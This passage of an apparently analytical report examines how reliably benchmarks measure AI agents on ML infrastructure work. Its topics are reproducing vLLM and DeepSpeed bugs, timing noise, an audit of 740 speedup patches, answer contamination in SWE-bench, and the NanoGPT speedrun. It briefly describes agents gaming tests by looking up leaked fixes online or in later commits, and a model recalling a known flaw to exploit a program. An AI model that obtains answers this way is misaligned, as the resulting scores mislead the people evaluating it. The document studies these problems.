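| 929 bugs in inference engines | Environment | 29% of causes |
| 705 causes of open-model failures | Environment and infrastructure | 45% |
| 849 issues in distributed frameworks | Any failure during installation or import | 25% |
| Bug-related issues in general frameworks | Mismatch with the target system | 18% |
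| 313 merged fixes in Transformers and vLLM | Incompatible environment | 0.3% |

The last share is low partly because a user with the wrong driver can install another one without anyone changing the library. Jiang and colleagues attribute another 15% of the fixes to incompatible interfaces or trouble with other packages. Still, the commit history that builders take their tasks from contains few environment problems, and builders encounter them only when they try to run the old code.

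A rebuild may also install newer library releases than the developers used, and these can break old code, as FlashInfer's did with vLLM's tests. In one case from Gao and colleagues, upgrading a dependency from version 4.2.0 to 4.2.1 stopped a FlashAttention kernel from compiling.

### A vLLM fix that needs two GPUs

Liu and colleagues discuss vLLM issue 3821, which maintainers fixed with pull request 4021. The pull request changed how vLLM allocates a cache. Its stated aim was to "avoid allocating a CUDA context for every GPU". A context is the state a program sets up on a GPU before it can run anything there, and it takes up memory even if the program does no further work on that GPU.

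A builder who wanted to make a task from this fix would need:

1. **At least two GPUs.** With only one, vLLM needs a context on "every GPU" anyway. The test would give the same result before and after the fix, so the builder would have to drop the task.
2. **The software of the time.** The old vLLM snapshot needs compatible versions of PyTorch, CUDA and the driver. Those versions may contain no code for a newer GPU.
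3. **A test of memory use.** vLLM can give correct answers with the bug still present. The test would have to start vLLM on one GPU and check whether memory use rises on the other.
4. **GPUs that nobody else is using.** Another program could take up memory during the test and make a correct patch fail.

Some fixes require unusual hardware to test. In issue 7472, vLLM did not detect that the GPUs in one machine supported different features. To reproduce this bug, a builder would need a machine with two different GPU models, but most rented servers contain identical GPUs.

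Other bugs need less hardware to reproduce than they first appear to. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Megatron-LM crash that occurred when a user split a model's layers between two groups of GPUs. Some arrays could arrive with their values no longer in one continuous sequence in memory. The fix replaced PyTorch's `view`, which can't always handle such arrays, with `reshape`, which can. A builder who understands the cause can create such an array on a laptop and trigger the same kind of error. But an agent that receives this small example no longer has to trace a crash in a large training job to the layout of one array.

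That shortcut isn't always available. Yu and colleagues also describe a DeepSpeed bug that appeared on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs and a terabyte of RAM. When another user tried a smaller machine, training stalled for an hour and the error didn't appear.

### Calculations that don't repeat exactly

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, and the order in which it combines the parts may vary between chips, kernels or even runs.

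A test therefore has to tolerate small differences. If the tolerance is too tight, a correct patch may fail on another GPU, and if it is too loose, a real fault may pass. The error can also be in the reference answer. In a FlashAttention report that Gao and colleagues examined, a kernel disagreed with a 16-bit reference but matched the same calculation done in 32 bits.

Some of this variation comes from bugs, so builders can't dismiss it all as rounding. Yu and colleagues describe a bug that made DeepSpeed return different outputs for identical inputs, even with a fixed random seed. Faulty attention code caused it, and the developers changed 1,155 lines to fix it.

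A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) summarises an analysis of 75 bugs and commits linked to flaky tests in machine-learning projects. The causes were randomness in the algorithms, misuse of programming interfaces, and hardware. Flaky tests are also a problem outside machine learning. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) cites a report that Google uses 2% to 16% of its resources to rerun them.

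Even a little flakiness matters when a task has many tests. If a correct patch passes each of 20 independent tests 95% of the time, it will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Allowing three attempts per test and requiring only one success cuts this to about 0.25%, but a faulty patch that fails a test half the time would then pass it 87.5% of the time.

### How noise decides a 3% speedup

Speed tests have the same problem, because a program's running time varies from run to run. Suppose the original code takes 100 milliseconds on average and a patch cuts this to 97. Individual timings have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, and the grader passes any patch that measures at least 2 milliseconds faster.

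If the grader times each version once, it might get 101 for the original and 96 for the patch, and pass the patch. An hour later, the same two versions might take 98 and 99, and the patch would fail. The table gives the probability of each kind of mistake if the timing errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Timings of each version | Real 3% speedup fails | Patch with no effect passes |
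|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 5 | 21% | 6% |
| 20 | 6% | Under 0.1% |

Averaging 20 timings makes the random error in the comparison about 4.5 times smaller, but it doesn't reduce an error that all 20 share. If the grader times the original on one machine and the patch on another that is 2% slower, repetition will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Alternating the two versions on the same machine avoids this. *SWE-Opt* (2026), another optimisation benchmark, measures variation within and between containers (isolated copies of the software environment) and accepts only effects larger than a threshold based on both.

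### Replaying 740 reference patches

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues tested how well existing benchmarks handle these problems by replaying all 740 human reference patches from *GSO*, *SWE-Perf* and *SWE-fficiency*.

They used four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, which Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. All had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. The researchers ran three rounds on each type, 12 replays in all, and checked every patch against the rule its own benchmark had used to admit it:

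- *GSO* requires each selected performance test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests.
- *SWE-Perf* requires 20 timings and a statistically supported gain of more than 5%.
- *SWE-fficiency* requires the average saving to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's timings.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
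| Ran in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the original in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |

Most of the losses came from timing. Only six tasks failed to run properly, for reasons that included missing dependencies, missing external data and a processor instruction that some machines didn't support.

*SWE-Perf* lost the most tasks, although its measurements varied least. The standard deviation across replays of a typical task was 1.4 percentage points, but the median change in running time was only 0.03%. In the other two benchmarks, the median patch cut running time by more than half, so variation of two to four points rarely mattered. The comparison is not quite even, because the *SWE-Perf* median is a statistically cautious estimate rather than a raw timing. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference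 to *SWE-Perf*'s use of a project's ordinary unit tests, which may barely run the code that the patch speeds up. The other two benchmarks use workloads meant to test speed.

Requiring success in all 12 replays is also strict. A task that met its rule 95% of the time would pass 12 independent replays only 54% of the time. *GSO*'s count of 39 is therefore a poor estimate of how many of its tasks are useful, especially since 91 of its patches were always faster than the original. The strict requirement is a weaker explanation for *SWE-Perf*'s count of 11, because most of its patches were slower than the original at least once.

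Strict rules keep tasks stable but can exclude small improvements, such as DeepSeek's method for choosing draft tokens. In the earlier example, twice the standard deviation is 4 milliseconds, so *SWE-fficiency* would usually reject the 3-millisecond saving however often the builders measured it.

### When one task changes the ranking

Chen and colleagues also compared the public rankings of eight models that appear on both *GSO* and *SWE-fficiency*, all run in the same agent scaffold. Nine of the 28 pairs of models were in opposite order in the two rankings. GPT-5 came seventh on *GSO* and second on *SWE-fficiency*.

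Part of the reason is the scoring. *GSO* counts the tasks on which an agent's correct patch is at least as fast as the reference patch. *SWE-fficiency* uses the speedup ratio, the agent's speedup divided by the human one, and combines the tasks with a harmonic mean:

score = number of tasks / sum over all tasks of (1 / speedup ratio)

The formula treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. If an agent matched the human engineers on 497 tasks and got the minimum on the last, that one result would lower its score from 1 to 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

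The real scores are almost as lopsided. The ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum in the formula, depending on the model, and a single task accounted for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's sum. When the researchers raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, six of the eight models changed rank. Scoring doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the benchmarks still disagreed on six pairs with *GSO*'s rule applied to both sets of results.

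This makes failed reruns more serious. *SWE-fficiency* scores a failed patch as if the agent had changed nothing. If the human patch made a program 100 times as fast, a failure gets a ratio of 0.01 and adds as much to the sum as 100 tasks where the agent matched the human engineers. A missing library on the grader's machine could therefore lower a model's rank.

Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions on the 450 *GSO* and *SWE-fficiency* tasks that had stayed valid. At least one submission beat the original code on 449 of them, and at least one matched or beat the human patch on 384. On the other 66, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the human speedup. No single model did this well, and picking the best of ten results favours lucky timings. Even so, by April 2026, when the researchers collected their data, the stable tasks left little room to measure further progress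 against the human patches.

### From ordinary processors to GPUs

These benchmarks consist mostly of general Python projects. *SWE-fficiency*, for example, uses nine repositories, including the numerical and data-analysis libraries NumPy, pandas and SciPy. The audit's cloud machines had no GPUs, so it did not involve GPU drivers or CUDA. Under 1% of tasks failed to run, but the rate would probably be higher for GPU work.

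GPU timings also depend on compilation and on the exact size of the workload. Many kernels compile when a program first calls them. In a Triton case that Gao and colleagues describe, the kernel took about 12 microseconds, but repeated compilation added 700 microseconds to each call. A grader who timed the whole call would mostly be measuring compilation. Changing one dimension of an attention calculation from 128 to 132 cut training throughput on H100 GPUs by about 40%, because the hardware handles some sizes much more efficiently than others.

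Replaying each GPU patch on several machines with the intended GPU would be a better check than replaying it on four different GPU models. Engineers often tune a kernel for one chip, and it can be a good optimisation even if it does nothing on another. The check would report separately whether the speedup carries over to other GPUs. Chen and colleagues did not replay *ISO-Bench*, so their audit can't show how many of its 54 tasks would stay valid. Tasks with large speedups probably would, but those close to the benchmark's 5% margin might not.

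### Faults that need thousands of GPUs

Ma and colleagues found that 45.1% of the bug symptoms they studied were specific to distributed frameworks. Many of these need only two GPUs to reproduce, but some faults are so rare that they appear only on a very large cluster.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a benchmark builder with one server would wait about 435 days for an interruption of any kind.

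Software bugs caused 7.1% of the interruptions. Another 5.5% came from numerical errors or silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers traced these 37 interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one silent-corruption event every week or two while training Gemini. An outsider whose server works properly could run the same software for years without seeing such an event.

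Other problems grow with the size of the job. Setting up communication between GPUs took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Halving that delay would save a lot of computing time on a large job, but the improvement might be too small to measure on eight GPUs. Measurement was also difficult at Meta, where Salpekar and colleagues wanted to repeat their recovery experiments to average out the noise but found runs of that size too expensive.

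### The tasks that are left

Benchmark builders tend to keep tasks that run on one machine with recent software. Nangia and colleagues excluded multi-GPU and very old commits from *ISO-Bench*. Jiang and colleagues could use only 139 of their 230 Transformers bugs in their local test environment, which covered versions 4.42.1 to 4.47.1. Speed benchmarks also favour large improvements, because measurement noise hides small ones.

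Research on bugs has a similar bias. Yu and colleagues studied 308 bugs, but only nine came from Megatron-LM, because the study included only closed issues labelled as bugs and linked to a merged fix. The results are therefore weak evidence about bugs in Megatron-LM.

An invented example shows how this can distort a score. Suppose 60 of a framework's 100 fixes need one GPU and 40 need several, and an agent can solve 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. It would solve 54% overall. If builders keep 50 of the single-GPU tasks but only five of the others, its expected score rises to about 66%. The error would be larger for a lab where most fixes involve several GPUs. The score could also be too low if agents are better at multi-GPU work, which nobody can rule out without testing them on it.

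The tasks that can still be run are very different from frontier-scale training. A typical one finishes in minutes on one machine, while engineers training frontier models work with thousands of machines and faults that may take days to find.

### What better reruns would cost

Containers are the usual way to keep old software running. They preserve the libraries and the CUDA version, but they use the host machine's driver and GPU. Benchmark builders therefore have to keep suitable GPUs available for as long as they want people to use the benchmark.

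Gao and colleagues suggest recording failures so that developers can replay them. A library would save the operation, the software versions, the GPU type, the kernel it used and, where necessary, the input. This would make it much easier to turn new bugs into tasks, but it can't recover unsaved information about old ones. Some inputs would also contain users' private data.

Benchmark builders can make results repeatable by forcing every calculation to run the same way each time. Meta did this to find faulty servers, running the same short training job on many of them and comparing the saved models. Its engineers had to turn off FlashAttention's optimisations to get identical results. A benchmark that did the same would no longer test the fast code that labs use.

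For multi-GPU bugs, Yu and colleagues recommend simulating several machines on one. In the vLLM example, a builder could replace the GPU functions with fake ones and count how many GPUs the program tries to use. The test would then run on a laptop, but it might reject a valid patch that called different functions. A builder with more money could cause faults deliberately and would then know the correct diagnosis. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into training jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But each job used hundreds of GPUs, and the tests took several days.

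Repeated timing is affordable on one GPU. If a timing takes ten minutes and a GPU costs $2 an hour, timing the original and reference versions of 54 tasks 20 times each would cost $720. Timing both versions of a single task 20 times each on 32,000 GPUs would cost about $427,000.

Builders could also publish a list of the tasks they dropped and the reason for each, with almost no extra work. If they had dropped most of the multi-GPU changes, readers of the list would know not to treat the score as evidence about distributed training.

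## Have models already seen the public answers?

Even a task that runs correctly can give a misleading score if the answer was in the model's training data, which researchers call pretraining exposure, or contamination. The reference patch for a task from vLLM or PyTorch is on the internet, often with a discussion of why it works. A model that remembers a merged fix needs less skill to write it again, so exposure could raise public scores without a matching rise on a lab's confidential tasks.

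### How an answer reaches a model

vLLM pull request 4021 stopped the server from setting up a context on every GPU. A model's training data could include the patch, the page where people explained and reviewed it, and the notes for the release that contained it. Every later version of vLLM also contains the repaired code until somebody rewrites it, so a developer who collects only today's copy of the repository, without its history, may still collect the answer.

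*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this last route in six bug-fixing benchmarks. More than 85% of the source repositories appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models. Over half of the fixes were still in the repositories' code.

Models can also encounter public code during reinforcement learning after pretraining, when developers train them on coding tasks. Many suitable tasks come from public repositories. *MemGym* (2026) describes SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 such tasks in Python with working environments and tests. An agent trained on vLLM tasks would learn the project's layout and conventions even if its developer excluded every benchmark task. This training can also use material from after the model's stated knowledge cutoff.

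Other leaks happen during the test. An agent with internet access can open the pull request, or install a newer vLLM and copy the repaired file. An agent given the complete Git repository may find the fix in later commits. Ding and colleagues closed both routes in *Φ-Bench*. Sometimes the answer is in the task description, because the user who reported the bug also suggested the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check in which 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches had their solution in the issue text or comments.

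Builders can close these routes with careful preparation. They can't remove anything from a model's training data.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tasks and models' exposure to the answers.

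OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

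OpenAI first suspected exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from the release notes. Exposure helps more when tests are bad, because a model that has memorized the merged change can supply details that nobody could work out from the description.

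The Megatron-LM tasks in *InfraDev* are a rough check on whether this happens in machine-learning infrastructure. The original descriptions left out names that the tests required, and neither model solved any of the tasks when given those descriptions. A model that remembered the merged changes well would have known some of the names. It could still have failed because the changes were so large, but memory evidently wasn't enough to solve these tasks.

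OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI gave the broken tasks, not exposure, as its reason for withdrawing the advice.

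According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores. Excluding them makes the scores more credible, but if each developer removes different tasks, their scores are harder to compare.

### Asking a model what it remembers

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench, including PyTorch and NumPy. They also deleted functions from files and asked models to rewrite them without a specification. On SWE-bench, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in a model's answers matched the real code, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

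A model can name the correct file without having seen the fix. Anyone who knows scikit-learn can guess roughly where to look when a user complains about its `RidgeClassifierCV` class. Liang and colleagues chose outside repositories that were also popular and public, so general familiarity should have helped there too, but some projects' files are harder to guess. PyTorch, for example, spreads related code across Python and C++.

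To test for exact recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and produced both the issue and the exact fix, a small change to a pattern for valid usernames. It is hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the task before.

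Another of OpenAI's examples is less convincing. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines, including a comment, that a fix had removed from the astronomy library Astropy. But those lines were in the public file before the fix, and GPT-5's question had already described the change. Claude had clearly seen Astropy's code, but it may not have seen the fix.

OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks the models remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a recall rate. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and looked for correct details that the model hadn't been given. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, so the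 smaller one is better evidence of exposure to the answer.

Tests of recall can miss a model that remembers the idea of a fix but writes it differently. They can also misclassify skill as memory, because two engineers might independently write the same null check. *SWE Atlas* found no sign of word-for-word copying in its own tasks, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorisation. Occasionally an agent leaves a more obvious clue, such as the comment signed "woosuk" that Nangia and colleagues found in a vLLM patch.

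### Working out what a model trained on

Wu and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require the model to recite the fix. They first test whether the model trained on the repository by giving it the beginning of a piece of code that recurs there and asking it to continue. They choose places where the next word is rare in other projects and hard to guess from context. Suppose a model that hadn't trained on the repository would guess right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting 20 or more right out of 100 would be only 0.2%, so a model that did that well probably trained on the repository.

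They then check whether the fix was still in the repository at the model's knowledge cutoff. If the code has changed too much to compare, they run the task's tests on the newer version. They tested this on three open models whose training data they knew. For SWE-bench Verified, the check ranked an exposed fix above an unexposed one about 94% of the time. Older methods, which use the probabilities a model assigns to each token, performed close to chance.

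Every closed model that Wu and colleagues analysed appeared to have trained on the benchmark's repositories. For agents using Claude 4 models, their method classed 326 of the 500 tasks as exposed. They then recalculated the leaderboard scores without the exposed tasks. The best agent fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, a relative loss of 5.2%, and the rest of the top ten lost up to 11.8%. Earlier models had depended much more on the exposed tasks, with a relative loss of 42.5% in 2023.

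Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. That is plausible, but models may have seen the answers to some of the remaining tasks. The method can class a task as unexposed because the project later rewrote the fix, even if the model read the original in an older copy or in the pull request. If newer models have read more of this material, that would also shrink the gap.

For bugs that would take a person one to four hours, all of the top ten agents still lost more than 20% of their success rate when the exposed bugs were removed. This could matter for machine-learning infrastructure, where many tasks are long. But only 25 bugs of this length remained. The leading agent went from fixing 19 of 42 to nine of 25, and two more fixes would have almost eliminated its loss.

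Exposure also doesn't guarantee success. The top agents consistently failed 30 tasks that Wu and colleagues classed as exposed, 16 of them mainly because they couldn't find the faulty code.

### Disguising the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues also removed the clues that might trigger a model's memory. They reworded the issue, reordered the code within files, rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translates the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the usual tests can grade the patch.

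| Model | Tasks | Original repository | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 Verified tasks with the most recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.27% | 17.27% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, lowering them by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own across the three models tested. Rewording the issue lowered them by at most two. Agents spent most of their extra effort navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 in the disguised version, but eventually submitted the same patch.

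Strange names could make code harder to understand even for a model that had never seen it. The 110 newer tasks were meant to test this, and the disguise didn't lower GPT-5.4-mini's score on them. But the model solved only 19, so a loss in proportion to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions the model took is more informative. It rose by 8% on the newer tasks and 76% on Verified, so most of the extra work on Verified probably came from losing familiar clues.

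### Comparing old material with new

Pretraining exposure should give a model no advantage on tasks created after its knowledge cutoff, so researchers can test for such an advantage by comparing the model's scores on tasks from before and after that date. Some argue that these comparisons show little effect. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper, which found that a task's difficulty did not depend on its date. But the models of 2023 solved only a few percent of the tasks, so memorization could have accounted for very few solutions.

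OpenAI's public and internal versions of ExploitBench, the test of attacks on security flaws, provide a more recent comparison. The internal version has 20 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026.

| Model | Public ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

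The internal results depend on how OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra 39.0% instead of 31.5%, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits on run length.

There is direct evidence that memory helped on the public set. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw but could not exploit it. According to OpenAI, the model then recalled a 2024 flaw and used that to take control of the program.

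The whole gap still can't be confidently attributed to exposure, partly because the public score combines five attempts at each flaw, while the internal one appears to be an average. If Astra had a 31.5% chance of exploiting each new flaw on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 85% of them. Some flaws are much harder than others, so repeated attempts would help less than that. Astra also scored 100% on the public set at its lowest reasoning effort, which suggests it didn't need much luck there. The new flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

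One way to measure the difference in difficulty would be to test a model whose training cutoff came before both sets, because pretraining exposure could not explain any gap in its scores. But a model old enough to predate the public flaws would probably fail on both sets.

Bug fixing shows a similar gap. In the same agent scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified tasks but 17.27% of the newer ones. The disguise lowered its Verified score by 11 points, much less than the 30-point difference between the sets. Most of the rest probably comes from the newer tasks being harder, though a model could still remember how a fix works after the names are changed.

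### Benchmarks that keep adding new tasks

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench collect recent tasks so that new models can't have seen the answers. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a version of SWE-bench's method designed to need little or no manual work. SWE-bench-Live's first release had 1,319 tasks, created between January 2024 and April 2025 and drawn from 93 repositories, and its developers planned to update it every month. The 110 newer tasks in the disguise experiment came from SWE-rebench's leaderboard for March 2026.

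The share of SWE-bench-Live tasks that come from machine-learning projects is unclear. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists AI and machine learning as one of the benchmark's five subject areas but doesn't give a count. An automated process for collecting tasks would probably miss many fixes that need several GPUs to test.

Refreshing the tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose one model scores 40% on March's tasks and its successor scores 46% on June's. The successor may be better, or June's tasks may be easier. With 110 tasks, each score also has a margin of error of about nine points. Running both models on the same tasks would remove the difference in difficulty, but the newer model may have trained on March's answers, so June's tasks are the fairer comparison if the older model is still available.

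Builders could keep the mix of repositories and task types constant from month to month. This would reduce accidental changes in difficulty but leave fewer tasks, because some projects may have no suitable fixes in a given month.

### How many new tasks vLLM could supply

A benchmark of new machine-learning tasks would soon run short of material. When a developer doesn't publish a model's knowledge cutoff, Wu and colleagues assume it is three months before the model's release. At its June 2026 rate of 1,918 commits a month, vLLM would add 5,754 commits in those three months. The table shows estimates of how many would become tasks if builders selected them as strictly as the builders of earlier benchmarks did. The estimates treat each commit as one pull request.

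| Selection method | Share of history kept | New tasks from vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Speedups, as in *ISO-Bench* | 39 of 15,234 commits | 15 |
| Large changes, as in *InfraDev* | 36 of 21,389 pull requests | 10 |
| Bug fixes, as in *SWE-bench* (2023) | 2,294 of about 90,000 pull requests | 147 |

If a model solved half of 15 speedup tasks, its score would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The estimate for bug fixes is more promising but probably too high for vLLM, because SWE-bench's repositories are general Python projects whose tests run on ordinary machines. vLLM is also unusually busy. SWE-bench-Live averaged only 0.9 tasks per repository per month, a rate that would give three tasks over the same period.

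Builders can keep collecting tasks after the model's release, since those are also new to it. But by the time they have enough, the developer may have released a successor, as OpenAI did eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Combining tasks from vLLM, SGLang, PyTorch and Megatron-LM would help more, but it would hide differences between projects like those in *ISO-Bench*.

### How much familiarity is realistic?

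Lab engineers know the public code too, and the models they use have learned it as well. Meta takes its production PyTorch code from the project's main branch, and DeepSeek built its inference engine mainly on vLLM. An agent that has learned these projects well would have the same advantage at such a lab as in a benchmark. Disguising the benchmark to remove that advantage could make the agent look less useful to the lab than it is.

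Knowing a codebase is different from knowing the fix for a particular bug, though. When a lab's training run fails in a new way, nobody has merged a fix yet. New tasks from an established project reproduce this situation best, because the agent can know the code but not the answer. With old tasks, the agent may have already seen both. The same is true of the NanoGPT speedrun, because its record-setting code is public.

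Much of a lab's code is private, so a model may lack even general familiarity with it. Epoch AI questions whether SWE-bench Verified scores carry over to closed codebases for this reason. A disguised repository matches such work more closely, because the agent has to explore code whose names it doesn't recognise. However, a lab could train a model on its private code, which would make the undisguised repository more realistic again. Outsiders generally don't know whether a lab has done this.

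None of these studies measured how much of vLLM, SGLang or Megatron-LM models have memorized. Models may have memorized fewer individual fixes from vLLM than from Django, because vLLM is much younger and its code changes so quickly that a fix may soon be replaced. Researchers could test this by changing the names in the *ISO-Bench* and *InfraDev* tasks and running each task with both the original and the new names.

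## What do the records of the NanoGPT training speedrun measure?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since 2024 its contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 80 seconds, and they publish the code for every record. Researchers use these records to compare how well AI agents and people make pretraining more efficient, and OpenAI runs a one-GPU version as an internal test. The recent records mostly measure how well contributors find many small gains when each experiment is quick and cheap.

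### The rules and the record so far

The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. Contributors train it on text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using one server with eight H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text that it hasn't trained on. At that loss, it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contributors can change the architecture, the optimiser, the hyperparameters and the kernels, but not the hardware or the target.

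*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the contest to a GPT-2 training program that the researcher Andrej Karpathy published in early 2024. The record time fell to about three minutes by January 2025 and barely moved until July. Contributors then cut it by 20% in three months, mostly with changes that nobody had published outside the contest's repository.

| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
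|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| 3 | 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimiser |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A faster way to compute attention |
| 21 | By May 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches of training text |
| 69 | Early 2026 | 95.2 seconds | Kernels that use memory better |
| 78 | March 2026 | 85.56 seconds | |
| | June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Found by an automated research system |

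Some of these times are calculated rather than measured directly. In *modded nanogpt*, the contest's repository, Jordan recommends running the code in a container for precise timing. Contributors' machines still differ in speed, so the maintainers subtract the time saved on a contributor's machine from the previous official record. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on a contributor's machine. The contributor's new version took 86.22 seconds on that machine, a saving of 0.52, so the new official record became 85.58.

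### Where the speed came from

In April 2026, METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify 77 records by how original they were. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented another 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times.

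Most of the early progress came from bringing an old design up to date. Record 12, for instance, cut training time by 30% by adopting FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers had just released, and record 7 only upgraded PyTorch. Of the first 20 records, only the one that introduced Muon came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. A late record is therefore a better starting point for testing whether an agent can come up with new ideas.

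The speedrun is well suited to evaluating AI agents because each record gives researchers the code from before and after an improvement, usually with an explanation, and the goal stays the same. An agent can start from any record, and researchers can compare its progress with what people did next. A run takes minutes at most, so researchers can confirm a result quickly.

The speedrun's record history leaves out most of the failures. One contributor spent roughly three days trying about 30 ideas, and only one worked. That idea, a new form of attention, became record 58 and cut the training time by 3.1%.

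### Agents among the record holders

By March 2026, the official history credited each of four records jointly to an AI agent and a person. Companies had built all four agents for research and optimisation rather than as general coding assistants. METR judged the agents' ideas shallow to moderate, but so were many recent human contributions, and four records are too few to show a difference between agents and people.

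*Aster* (2026) describes one of these systems, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by improving how the kernels loaded data and avoiding repeated calculations. Two earlier systems, Locus and Hiverge, had made gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. The fourth, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring the `window_size` setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

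Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a larger gain. The company's system proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment. In June it reduced the training time by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

METR could not tell how much people had guided the first four agents, how many attempts had failed or how much computing power the agents had used. These records show that agents can contribute, but they are poor evidence of how efficiently agents work. They also complicate later comparisons, because an agent that starts from a recent record has to improve on other agents' work as well as people's.

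### Asking agents to repeat known improvements

Zhao, Magka and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). In each task, an agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The benchmark leaves out the PyTorch upgrade.

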